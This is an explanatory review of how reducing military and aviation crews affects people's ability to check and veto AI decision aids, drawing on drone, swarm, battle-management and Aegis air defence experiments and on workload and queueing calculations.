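# Crew reduction and human oversight of AI decision aids in military systems and aviation

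## What crew reduction is and what the remaining people must do

Crew reduction means having fewer people do a job. In armed forces and aviation, it usually comes with software that takes over part of the work, so the remaining people spend less time operating equipment and more time watching it. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, sketch this change for a warship. In their larger team, a leader directs several operators, who each control one subtask with some help from a machine. In the smaller team, software runs two of those subtasks and one person monitors both.

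The person at the console no longer performs either task, and may have only a rough idea of the state of each when the software makes a mistake. That person still has the right to step in, and on paper the smaller team can do everything the larger one did. Much of the argument about smaller crews in air defence, airliner cockpits, drone control and targeting staffs is about whether the person can still recognise a wrong recommendation and reject it before it takes effect.

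### Three kinds of cut

An organisation can assign fewer operators to each system, as in Frizell and Weir's example or in proposals to leave one pilot instead of two at the controls of an airliner in cruise. It can give each operator more systems to run, such as several drones at once. It can also assign fewer reviewers to each recommendation, as in a targeting cell where about 20 people handle work that once took a much larger staff.

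These cuts strain people in different ways. A lone pilot has no cross-check, in which one crew member verifies another's decision or action. A drone operator with more aircraft has to divide the same attention among them. Reviewers have less checking time, the person-seconds available to examine one recommendation before someone has to accept or reject it. For example, ten reviewers who receive 600 recommendations an hour have 60 person-seconds for each. Two reviewers would have 12, or 6 if the software also doubled its output.

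### How people and software share the work

A decision aid is software that classifies a situation or recommends an action to a person who has the authority to decide. It might label a radar track as a hostile missile and propose firing at it. People who work with such software often exercise supervisory control, which means they set goals for an automated system, watch it and intervene when needed, instead of operating it directly. For example, an officer supervises a cruise missile by choosing its target and letting its computer fly it. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe supervisory control as intermittent contact in which the person sends commands to a computer and receives feedback from it.

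Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that their tasks demand. Researchers measure it by asking people for ratings, observing their performance or timing how long tasks occupy them. It can vary widely within one mission. For someone in charge of several drones, workload is low while the aircraft cruise or loiter, and it rises sharply for the approach and the bombing. Cummings and colleagues plot performance against workload as a hump, with people performing badly when workload is very low or very high. When workload is low, the difficulty is vigilance, the readiness to notice rare events during long periods when little happens. For example, a radar operator needs vigilance on a night when every aircraft so far has been an airliner.

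What the system does if the person does nothing also matters. In approval mode, the system acts only if a person authorises it, while in override mode it acts unless a person stops it in time. The US Army's Patriot air defence missile system has both modes. Its operator either has to approve a launch or, in the automatic setting, has roughly 15 seconds to reject one. An overloaded operator delays the system in approval mode, possibly while a real missile is approaching, but lets it fire in override mode. Approval mode does not guarantee scrutiny, though, because people can develop automation bias, relying on a machine's output instead of checking the evidence themselves.

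### What a veto requires

A veto is a person's rejection of a machine's recommendation or action before it takes effect. To use it well, a person needs more than a reject button. They must notice that something is wrong and have information independent of the software, enough time, the skill to judge, and the authority to refuse. Frizell and Weir's requirements for warships largely overlap with these. They want operators to have a way to observe the system's state, an understanding of what that state implies, the skill to act, and time.

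Problems can be hard to notice because automation can hide them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that an automatic controller may keep correcting for a fault, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Independent information is information a person can compare with the software's recommendation. Without it, they have little basis for agreeing or disagreeing. Cummings and colleagues report a trial of two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One gave operators detailed data with light filtering, and the other used a search algorithm to narrow the options and presented them graphically. In preliminary results, military users generally found that the detailed display created too much workload and that the graphical one had too little detail for them to understand the problem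 completely. A display that reduces workload enough for a small crew can therefore also remove the information its members need to object to a recommendation.

Operators need time to understand the situation as well as to press a button. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A Patriot operator's 15 seconds to veto is not directly comparable, since someone already on watch knows at least part of the situation, but a veto that fast depends heavily on what the operator knew beforehand.

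Judging a machine's output well includes knowing what the machine can do. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, cite the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which software that the pilots had never heard of pushed the nose down. Skill also fades without use. Frizell and Weir add that on a highly automated warship, the person who has to step in may well be someone for whom the task is only a secondary duty.

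Authority to refuse depends partly on rules, but also on whether people feel free to use it. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the night operators would turn off the automatic control and run the process by hand unless managers stayed on site. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed plant, but those operators evidently could always turn off the automatic control and felt free to do so only when nobody senior was there.

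Cutting headcount directly affects noticing and time, because fewer people watch the same displays and each recommendation gets less of the crew's time. The effect on the other three requirements is indirect. The sensors still supply the same independent information, but the colleague who used to read one of them may have gone. Skill declines over months as software takes over the work that gave people practice. Formal authority usually stays the same, but a lone junior operator with a queue of recommendations may find it harder to refuse one than a member of a full team would. Headcount is a poor way to judge a crew because the quality of displays and training can preserve or ruin these three requirements, whether or not the crew is cut.

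### Why organisations cut crews

Saving money is the most clearly quantified motive for reducing crews. In *Measuring the Impact of Advanced Technology on Manning Combat Information Centers* (1999), US Navy researchers Martin, Campbell and Cannon-Bowers estimated the savings from removing 23 combat-system sailors from each of 32 planned DD-21 destroyers. The Navy would save $1.3 billion in direct costs over 35 years, and almost double that with indirect costs such as training and support. The direct savings come to about $50,000 a year for each of the 736 posts removed. Martin and colleagues did not compare these savings with the cost of the consoles and software that would have to do the sailors' work.

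A navy may also cut crews because it cannot fill them. The US Navy missed its recruiting target by 7,450 sailors in 2023. *Navy exceeds recruiting goal with over 45,000 new sailors* (Ceder, 2026) reports that it has met its goal every year since and recruited 45,112 people in fiscal 2026. But new recruits take time to reach the ships. In December 2025 the Navy still had more than 20,000 unfilled posts at sea, according to USNI News figures cited by the trade site ClearanceJobs. More than 16,000 of these were for the most junior sailors. Training delays were making the shortage worse, and the Navy expected to need another two to three years to close the gaps. By late 2026, a lack of volunteers is therefore a weaker argument for smaller crews than it was in 2023, but a lack of trained sailors aboard remains a fairly strong one. Unfilled posts also reduce a ship's crew without any plan or new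 software to make up for the missing operators.

Frizell and Weir put reducing danger first among the reasons for smaller crews. A warship with fewer people aboard exposes fewer of them to enemy fire, so a smaller crew is a goal even if it saves no money. This reason can justify a small crew that performs no better than a large one, provided it performs well enough.

Speed is another reason to adopt decision aids. Tate and Cooke's *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* describes a UK Ministry of Defence research project that built software agents to work alongside naval commanders. Tate and Cooke expect faster and more numerous threats, and more data than people can process unaided. One agent they envisage would directly replace the operator who compiles the picture of aircraft around the ship. The project aimed to improve decisions and deliberately did not pursue crew reduction for its own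 sake, though Tate and Cooke think reductions "should be possible" once the technology matures and people trust it. The need for speed is hard to reconcile with the veto, since a navy that buys software because people are too slow then asks those same people to check its work.

### Why software does not replace a person one for one

Bainbridge had seen this difficulty in process plants and on flight decks. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest. The operator may be left with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for any of them. The operator also takes on two new duties, monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

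Monitoring is difficult to sustain. Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Taking over is also difficult because the process is usually behaving abnormally at that point, so the operator ought to be more skilled than average and less busy. Instead, long periods of monitoring have let the operator's skill decay, and the emergency adds to the workload.

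Bainbridge argued that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer makes it faster than a person, weighing more factors by more exact criteria. No one can then verify in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and the person can only judge whether the output looks acceptable. She asked whose decision should prevail if the organisation installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, and called the monitor's job "an impossible task". Her conclusion is hard to dispute when the person has only the software's own inputs, but it seems too strong for many military decisions, where the person may veto the output because of a fact the software never had. For example, an officer who knows that a friendly aircraft is due back on a certain bearing can reject a "hostile" label without redoing any calculation.

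Later researchers called the underlying error the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a human task without changing the rest of the work. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues write in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that a main reason researchers pursue full autonomy is to save on salaries, as in the US Navy's hope of crewing large ships with fewer people. They argue that automating a subtask redistributes work and creates new dependencies between the remaining people and machines. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) likewise reject lists that assign some tasks to people and others to machines, because automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Hollnagel and Dekker describe anaesthetic teams who, after receiving a new patient-monitoring system, had to assign channels, label them and rearrange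 the screen before every operation just to follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

A decision aid can add more work than it saves. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with the computer's help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer.

The most important consequence for crew size is that no one can treat automation as a "one-for-one substitute" for people, as Martin and colleagues concluded. Automation suits routine tasks, which burden people least. Badly applied, it reduces work further in quiet periods and can add to it at the busiest moments, when the operator must supervise and diagnose the machine while fighting the ship. A navy that measures average workload after installing such a system will find its crew underemployed, and may remove someone it needs when workload peaks. Training can also reduce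 the savings. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training that person.

A smaller crew may still be able to do the job, and Martin and colleagues were working towards a large cut. They thought existing crews were large in great part because of how the Navy bought equipment. Each new sensor or weapon came with its own displays, controls and procedures, and sometimes with enough extra work to require a new post. If engineers designed one console around the whole mission and organised the team so that its members needed to talk to each other less, some of that work would disappear instead of moving to the remaining crew. The Navy later tested this idea with a half-size air defence team for its Aegis warships.

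Frizell and Weir are more cautious. They would automate a task where an operator stays in control, or where software can handle all of it and the ship can tolerate a software failure without a rescue. They would avoid having software run a task while a person stands by. Bainbridge similarly argued that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, no one should build the plant. Extra operators would not help, because they could not work out what was happening in time.

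## How workload grows when one operator supervises more machines

A military drone has usually needed several operators. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* links the drive to reduce manning with efforts to have one person run several aircraft. How many one person can run depends on how often each aircraft needs help, how long the help takes, and whether several need it at once.

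### Fan-out and waiting time

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can control before performance drops. Researchers estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a machine runs acceptably unattended, and interaction time, which is how long an operator takes to bring the machine back to acceptable performance.

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone flies acceptably for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. During those nine minutes the operator can attend to nine other drones, so fan-out is ten. The operator can reach ten only if they are busy every second, notice every problem immediately and never have two drones needing help at once.

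Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, treated that figure as an ideal upper bound and added the time drones spend waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. It also waits while the operator works out a solution, and Cummings and Mitchell counted that wait as part of interaction time.

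Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example also waits a minute, fan-out drops from 10 to 5.5.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulation. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four drones attacking enemy air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with thirteen, using one of four decision aids: a table of times, a graphical timeline, a timeline with recommendations for relieving busy periods, or a timeline in override mode. In override mode, the software armed and fired the weapons itself, and operators had 30 seconds to veto.

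Unnoticed problems caused the most waiting, with a mean of 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for working out solutions and 35 seconds for queues. Including the waits lowered the capacity estimates for the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the aid. Even in override mode, where the software did the most, the reduction was 36%. Operators whose aid recommended schedule changes became absorbed in fixing predicted bottlenecks, lost track of their four drones and could not control them effectively. Following a recommendation sometimes removed one conflict and created another.

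Only three people used each aid, so the ranking of the aids is weak evidence. The large share of waiting due to unnoticed problems is more convincing, because it did not differ significantly between aids. Cummings and Mitchell counted waiting in this category only when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing else. Most of the delay therefore built up while the operator looked free, and a supervisor who judged the crew's workload by how busy it looked would have seen spare capacity.

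### Why delay rises faster than load

Utilisation is the fraction of an operator's time spent on tasks. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators passed 70%. Performance can fall even when operators have almost a third of their time free because work arrives unevenly, and free time before a burst of recommendations does not help them clear it.

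Suppose software issues a recommendation every 30 seconds on average, and a person takes 20 seconds on average to check one. Assume that arrivals are random and that checking times follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few long ones. Each operator takes items in order and finishes every check. Over a long period, the average time from a recommendation's arrival to a decision is:

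Time to clear = average checking time / (1 − utilisation)

If two operators split the recommendations at random, each receives one a minute and is busy a third of the time. A recommendation takes 20 / (2/3) = 30 seconds to clear on average, including 10 seconds of waiting. One operator working alone is busy two-thirds of the time, and a recommendation takes 20 / (1/3) = 60 seconds. Removing one person therefore doubles the share of time the remaining operator is busy and quadruples the wait, from 10 seconds to 40. If each check then slows from 20 seconds to 25, perhaps because the radar tracks are ambiguous, the operator is busy 83% of the time and a recommendation takes 150 seconds. At 30 seconds a check, the queue would grow without limit.

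We can use the same assumptions to calculate how often a check would finish too late in an override-mode system that acts after 60 seconds.

| Crew and average check | Utilisation | Average time to clear | Checks finished too late for a 60-second veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two operators, 20 seconds | 33% | 30 seconds | 14% |
| One operator, 20 seconds | 67% | 60 seconds | 37% |
| One operator, 25 seconds | 83% | 150 seconds | 67% |

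The comparison slightly favors the single operator because it assumes that two people split the items in advance. If they draw from one shared queue instead, they clear each item in 22.5 seconds on average, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. Real operators, however, can hurry, which shortens the queue but leaves less time to check each recommendation. A crew with no visible backlog may therefore be keeping up by spending less time on each check.

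### Experiments with missiles and drones

In an experiment by Cummings and colleagues, people supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles, with new targets arriving every four minutes or every two. Each combination yielded 13 or 14 results. At both rates, performance and situational awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Cummings and colleagues note that air traffic control studies also found a significant decline beyond 16 aircraft.

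The number of machines one operator can supervise depends heavily on the task, so sixteen is not a general limit. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports a series of simulations with experienced military operators. In the first, five operators only monitored the health of drones, such as engine and communications status. With a paper checklist and one drone on screen at a time, they found monitoring five drones exhausting within an hour, and they took 13 minutes on average to find the source of a fault. With all the drones on one screen and warning indicators added, they spotted most faults in about five seconds and could monitor ten drones just as well. With even simpler indicators, they managed about 15 and reported losing control when the 17th arrived.

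Porat and colleagues then added graphs of each measurement over time so that operators could work out why a drone was failing. Operators found the source in under five minutes in 95% of cases, but they could supervise only about ten drones because diagnosis took attention away from the rest. This matters for the veto, since someone who rejects a recommendation often needs to know why it is wrong as well as that something has changed. Operators who can notice warnings from up to 15 drones may be able to understand the warnings from only 10.

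Running missions was much harder than monitoring health. Porat and colleagues first had ten operators track a vehicle through a city with either one drone or two linked drones. The operators kept the target locked 42% of the time with two drones, compared with 31% with one. The second drone followed the first automatically, so the operator had only one camera to steer. Each operator was then given three drones and three separate jobs: guarding a building, following a suspicious vehicle and scanning a shoreline. Only three of the ten completed the four-minute scenarios with some success, and the other seven gave up. Three unrelated jobs were too much for most of them, even though the eight events in each scenario never coincided.

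Comparisons of teams with single operators give some support to smaller crews. When two people shared two drones, they missed 2% of vehicles leaving a building and 3% of those entering. One person with two drones missed 2% and 4%. Teams more often reported the same vehicle twice (15% of cases, against 5% for single operators) and took longer to settle into the mission (ten minutes, against six). Team members found the job calm, almost boring, while single operators found it challenging but manageable.

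The results changed with three drones. A team of three missed 1% of entries and exits, while a single operator missed 3%, even though only the single operator had software tools that linked the drones and automated camera movements. But the team reported 25% of vehicles more than once, compared with 8% for the single operator, and took 13 minutes to settle in, compared with 3.5. With four drones, single operators felt lost and sometimes ignored one of the video feeds, but the team of four also struggled, talking constantly and making many duplicate reports. Porat and colleagues concluded that one person could not control more than three drones, even with the tools. The groups in these comparisons had only five to eight people, and all the jobs involved watching one building. A second operator seems more useful when the two people have separate tasks than when both would be looking at the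 same thing.

These experiments measured how people detect events and manage aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell did not report how many inappropriate firings operators vetoed in override mode, and Porat and colleagues did not report a trial with false warning indicators. Operators who also had to judge whether the software was wrong would probably manage fewer machines.

### One commander and a hundred robots

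The US defence research agency DARPA tested much larger numbers in its OFFSET programme, which sent swarms of small ground robots and drones into mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied one team at the final exercise in November 2021. They concluded emphatically that one person can supervise such a swarm.

The commander worked in virtual reality and gave orders to groups of vehicles. One order might send several drones to survey a building, with software choosing the drones and each drone planning its own route. In an Oregon State University article, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it. On the main days of data collection, the swarms had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

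Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm turned these into a workload estimate every five seconds. Across 12 shifts, only 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates were in the overload range. But overload was much more common on 16 November, when important visitors watched and the team tried to keep as many vehicles as possible in the air. During the first 35 minutes, 16.2% of estimates, or almost six minutes, were in overload, although the mean for the period was within the normal range. Workload spiked as the commander tried to free vehicles that were blocking each other, and again while working out which returning vehicles had finished their jobs and which the simulated enemy had disabled. The longest continuous overload, three minutes and 35 seconds, came after the visitors left, as the commander tried to count the vehicles still active.

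These results show that one trained person can direct a very large swarm, which is more than the earlier drone experiments suggest. How comfortably they can do it is less certain. Only two commanders took part, and both had been on the project since 2017. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload with a model instead of measuring it, although one commander rated visual work as the largest part of the load. The enemies, bombs and civilians were printed tags that the robots could recognise easily, so the exercise showed little about whether a commander would notice a robot misidentifying a person.

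The single commander also depended on other people, who placed the vehicles, changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the system that passed on orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided its people into five roles. Its commander planned the mission, someone else directly commanded the swarm, and a "swarm health engineer" had a separate role. Some of these jobs exist only because of short-lived batteries and test-range safety rules, but a navy or army that counted only the commander would badly underestimate the staff it needed.

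Swarm size can also change during a mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had disappeared. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. But after a small reduction, people tended to report at least as much work as when the swarm had already been at the smaller size, perhaps because the larger swarm was still affecting them. When the swarm grew by eight drones at once, people were less accurate than when it had stayed at the larger size. The participants were online volunteers doing a simple visual task, so the numbers do not carry over to military operators. Still, an operator who can handle 20 drones from the start of a mission may do worse when starting with 12 and receiving eight more from a colleague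 partway through.

### AI help for pilots and air battle managers

Recent US trials have focused more on how fast software can produce decisions. The US Air Force's DASH experiments gave AI tools to air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to targets as a battle changes. The experiments compared their results with those of crews working without the tools.

The second experiment, in July 2025, tested software for matching weapons to targets. According to *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025), the software made a recommendation in less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 20 seconds per solution, one person would need about 33 hours to check one tool's output. A crew needs only one good solution per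 problem, so nobody would check them all, but whoever chooses among the roughly 300 solutions to each problem has to rely on the software's ranking.

Some of the options were bad. The Department of War said that 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment would have raised the share above 90%. In *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example was software that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud.

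In the third experiment, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain planned longer sequences of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The best system's plans were viable 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human crews' plans. This is strong evidence that AI can reduce the work of planning, although it compares the best machine with typical crews. The result also makes the human veto harder to justify in its usual form, because people whose own plans fail about half the time may be poor judges of plans that nearly always work. They may still be useful judges if spotting a flaw in a finished plan is much easier than writing a plan in a hurry.

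The Air Force continued the trials in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions in another battle management experiment in July, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covered a further DASH trial in September. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the Air Force Research Laboratory's work on DASH, said of the latest trial that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's cognitive resources, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Neither that article nor the official accounts of the 2025 trials give workload figures to support this or report how many bad recommendations the operators accepted. The software made mistakes in 2025, so the trials included wrong recommendations by accident, but the published results describe the quality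 of the software's output and not how well people checked it.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an older experiment that tested those checks deliberately, using a simulation in which people chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy. Some had an aid that only organised the information. Others had one that ranked the options or picked the best, and was right either 80% or 60% of the time. Correct recommendations made people faster and more accurate. Wrong ones sharply reduced accuracy, while people with only organised information had no such drop. The drop was larger with the more reliable aid, probably because people had learned to trust it. If that pattern continues at higher reliability, a crew using a tool that is right 97% of the time would have few errors to catch but would be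 poorly prepared to catch them.

Fighter pilots may face the heaviest combination of tasks. The US Air Force plans to buy more than 1,000 uncrewed combat aircraft, and one option is for pilots to direct them from the cockpit. In *Cockpit or Command Center?*, the think tank CSIS imagines one F-35 with two uncrewed aircraft and, elsewhere, ten fighters with 100, or ten per pilot. These ratios are illustrations, not test results. CSIS warns that the information from modern aircraft already overwhelms pilots, and that uncrewed aircraft unable to act on their own initiative would add to the load. Porat and colleagues' operators reached their limit at three drones, even though they sat in a control room and had nothing else to fly, so ten per pilot seems plausible only if the aircraft need very little direction.

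*Eyes in the Sky* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, considered whether fighter pilots could also do the battle manager's job, directing uncrewed aircraft and other units from their own cockpits. It concluded that fighters could complement dedicated battle management aircraft and their crews but could not replace them in the near term.

### Too little work, and the peaks an average hides

Supervising machines often involves very little work between peaks. An operator with too little to do may lose alertness or stop following the situation, and then has to work out what is happening just when decisions become urgent. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, drones could wait for minutes while their operator was idle. Porat and colleagues' results for single operators with two drones suggest that giving an underused operator more machines can improve performance up to a point.

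Setting the number of machines per operator by average workload is dangerous because the average hides peaks. Suppose ten recommendations arrive at once and nothing else happens for the rest of the hour. At 20 seconds each, one operator spends 200 seconds on them, so utilisation for the hour is under 6%. Yet the tenth recommendation gets its decision after three minutes and 20 seconds, and in override mode with a 60-second window, the software acts on seven of the ten before the operator has finished checking them. A second operator would halve the time to clear the queue, but average utilisation would fall below 3%, which would make that post look like the first one to cut.

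Workload during the crew's busiest few minutes is a more useful measure. The OFFSET data allow this analysis because Adams and colleagues kept workload estimates for every five seconds. Their exercises are less informative about underload. The algorithm found none, but the shifts lasted only one to three and a half hours, and the commanders had a mission to run throughout.

Engineers have tried to even out the operator's workload with adaptive automation, which gives tasks to the software when the operator is overloaded and returns them when the operator has time. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested it on 24 US Army aviators doing several simulated cockpit tasks at once. Aviators understood the situation better when they could choose whether to hand over a task than when the software took it. They had a higher workload and understood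 the situation less well when displays explained what the automation was doing and why. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing these explanations only on request.

For routine cockpit tasks this seems sensible. It suits a recommendation to fire less well, because an operator who cannot see the reasons has little to check. The study involved one person and one set of tasks, so it does not show how much explanation someone supervising several drones could absorb. It does suggest that crew planners should count explanations as work and include extra seconds for them in the checking time.

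### Whether better autonomy removes the limit

These limits may ease as the machines improve. If a drone can fly for 18 minutes unattended instead of nine, and needs only one minute of help, the basic formula gives a fan-out of 19 instead of 10. There is good evidence that better automation helps. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of earlier research, reports that workload can stay constant as a swarm grows if the operator controls the group instead of its members. The OFFSET commanders directed far more vehicles than anyone could have steered individually. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, waiting reduced capacity least with the most automated aid.

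Fan-out also depends on how long a machine waits for help and how long the help takes. Better software tends to leave the operator with the hard problems, which take longer to solve and, after a long quiet period, may take longer to notice. The drone in the earlier example waited one minute and needed one minute of help, for a fan-out of 5.5. If its neglect time doubles to 18 minutes, but waiting and help also double to two minutes each, fan-out is 18 / (2 + 2) + 1, which is still 5.5. Autonomy increases capacity only if it lengthens neglect time by a larger proportion than it lengthens the total time spent on waiting and help.

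Some kinds of decision also become more numerous as machines are added, however well each one flies. Suppose 50 armed drones each propose one strike an hour, and a person must spend a minute checking each proposal. The operator's utilisation is 83%, which is above the 70% mark, and better navigation would not reduce it. The only ways to lower it are to check faster, add people or let one approval cover several strikes. Group control uses the last method. Near the end of the visitors' session, an OFFSET commander gave one order that would have assigned nearly 60 vehicles. This saves a great deal of work, but the commander approves a plan for the group without examining what each vehicle will do.

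The fan-out formula also assumes that machines need help independently of each other, but real ones often fail together. On 17 November the OFFSET team had trouble with its communications network for an hour and a half, and each time the network restarted, the team had to restart every vehicle too. A long average neglect time helps little when one fault affects the whole swarm. To handle such faults, an organisation needs either enough people to attend to many machines at once or machines that can stop safely on their own.

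## Halving a warship's air defence team: the US Navy's Aegis experiments

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had a full crew and carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft and directing missiles at them. Some of the crew thought the airliner was descending towards the ship, but it was climbing, and Aegis had the correct altitude. Osga (2003) points out in *Human-Centered Shipboard Systems and Operations* that such readings do not help a crew much unless the display clearly shows how they have changed.

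A congressional investigation suggested that stress may have contributed, and the Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. In its early tests, experienced officers periodically lost track of what was happening. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers confused aircraft with similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information.

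The researchers built an extra display for the captain and the tactical action officer, who work together on these decisions. The display reorganised data the ship already had and did little filtering, because the researchers wanted to leave as much of the decision-making as possible to people. Eight expert teams each ran two scenarios with the display and two without. When they had the display, the teams needed significantly fewer conversations to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. Team size stayed the same and each team was compared with itself, so this is fairly good evidence that the display itself helped.

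### A smaller team on new consoles

The Manning Affordability Initiative aimed to cut the crew by using better consoles. The Office of Naval Research funded it and the office in charge of the planned DD-21 destroyer managed it. Martin and colleagues defined success as showing that a team half the size of an Aegis air defence team could do the job.

The initiative's new console, the multi-modal watchstation, had four screens and accepted touch, keyboard, mouse and speech input. It affected the crew mainly through software that did part of their work. On an Aegis console, an operator had to notice a new aircraft, select it, gather evidence about it and enter an identity, and a second person usually reported it by radio. The prototype's software used a standard set of rules to mark each aircraft as, for example, an airliner, a friendly aircraft or a possible enemy. It also drafted radio reports,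 queries to unknown aircraft and warnings. Operators could approve, delay or cancel a draft or pass it to a colleague, but they could not edit it.

The test scenario came from Navy training. In *Calibrating and Validating a Human Performance Model*, Scott-Nash, Carolan and colleagues describe an easy hour and a hard hour, each with about 45 minutes of real activity. The two hours included 79 aircraft, and evaluators scored the team's handling of 25 of them. The hard hour had more aircraft, and they were more threatening and more ambiguous. Across the scenario, some aircraft vanished from radar and reappeared, friendly aircraft crossed into enemy airspace, and enemy aircraft posed as airliners.

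Eight Aegis teams ran the scenario on their existing equipment, mostly aboard ships in port. Smaller teams later ran it on the prototype in a Navy laboratory. Brockett, Scott-Nash and Pharmer's *Verifying and Validating the Aegis Air Defense Warfare Human Performance Model* gives the cut as eight people to four in one place and nine to five in another. The difference appears to be whether the air intercept controller, who directs friendly fighters, is counted. Osga counts eight air defence members plus this controller in each Aegis team. He gives the size of the prototype teams as both four and five, so the fifth member was probably the controller. The cut is 50% without the controller and 44% with one.

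The number of smaller teams also varies between accounts. Osga reports six teams on a basic version of the prototype and two on an enhanced version with more decision aids. Freeman, Pharmer and colleagues (2002), in *Complementary Methods of Modeling Team Performance*, report only six, presumably those on the basic version. Brockett and colleagues say the small teams had two hours of training on the new system, while Osga says full team tests required six to eight hours. Both are short times, which counts in the prototype's favour because the Aegis teams were using equipment they already knew.

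### Faster reports and earlier warnings

On average, the smaller teams began to report a new aircraft 30% sooner after it appeared on radar than the larger teams did. They also missed fewer reports, and their results varied much less from team to team. The two teams with the enhanced version missed only one report between them.

The most impressive result concerns an aircraft called track 132. Over several minutes, changes in its course, speed, altitude and position suggested that it might be hostile, and it eventually attacked. Only one of the eight Aegis teams noticed these changes, and only two queried or warned the aircraft. Seven engaged the incoming missile, but only after the attack had begun. All eight prototype teams noticed the changes, issued a query or warning and engaged the missile. Even with so few teams, the difference in how many noticed the changes is unlikely to be due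 to chance.

A person needs to notice this kind of thing to reject a wrong recommendation. Having more people did not guarantee noticing more. The full-size teams had twice as many people looking, but they had to work out what was happening from displays that did not make the trend obvious.

### Workload in the easy hour and the hard hour

The researchers measured workload in three ways. Crew members rated themselves after each hour on ten scales, six about the tasks and four about teamwork. Team leaders estimated how much of each member's capacity the work had taken. Expert observers scored each person from 1 to 7 every ten minutes.

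Average workload per person was 12% lower on the prototype by self-rating, 2% lower by the leaders' estimates and 32% lower by the observers' scores. The team was also about half the size, so if we take the self-ratings at face value, its total workload fell by more than half. Much of the work of the people removed had therefore disappeared or moved to the software, rather than to the people who remained.

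The results differed between the two hours, which the averages don't show. In the table below, the easy hour on the existing consoles is 100 for each measure, and the other figures are calculated from the percentages that Brockett and colleagues report.

| Who rated the workload | Existing consoles, easy hour | Existing consoles, hard hour | Prototype, easy hour | Prototype, hard hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
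| Crew members | 100 | 111 | 83 | 103 |
| Team leaders | 100 | 112 | 90 | 117 |
| Observers | 100 | 127 | 64 | 92 |

The prototype reduced workload much more in the easy hour than in the hard one. From the easy hour to the hard hour, self-rated workload rose 11% on the existing consoles and 23% on the prototype. The leaders' estimates rose 12% and 28% respectively, and the observers' scores rose 27% and 44%.

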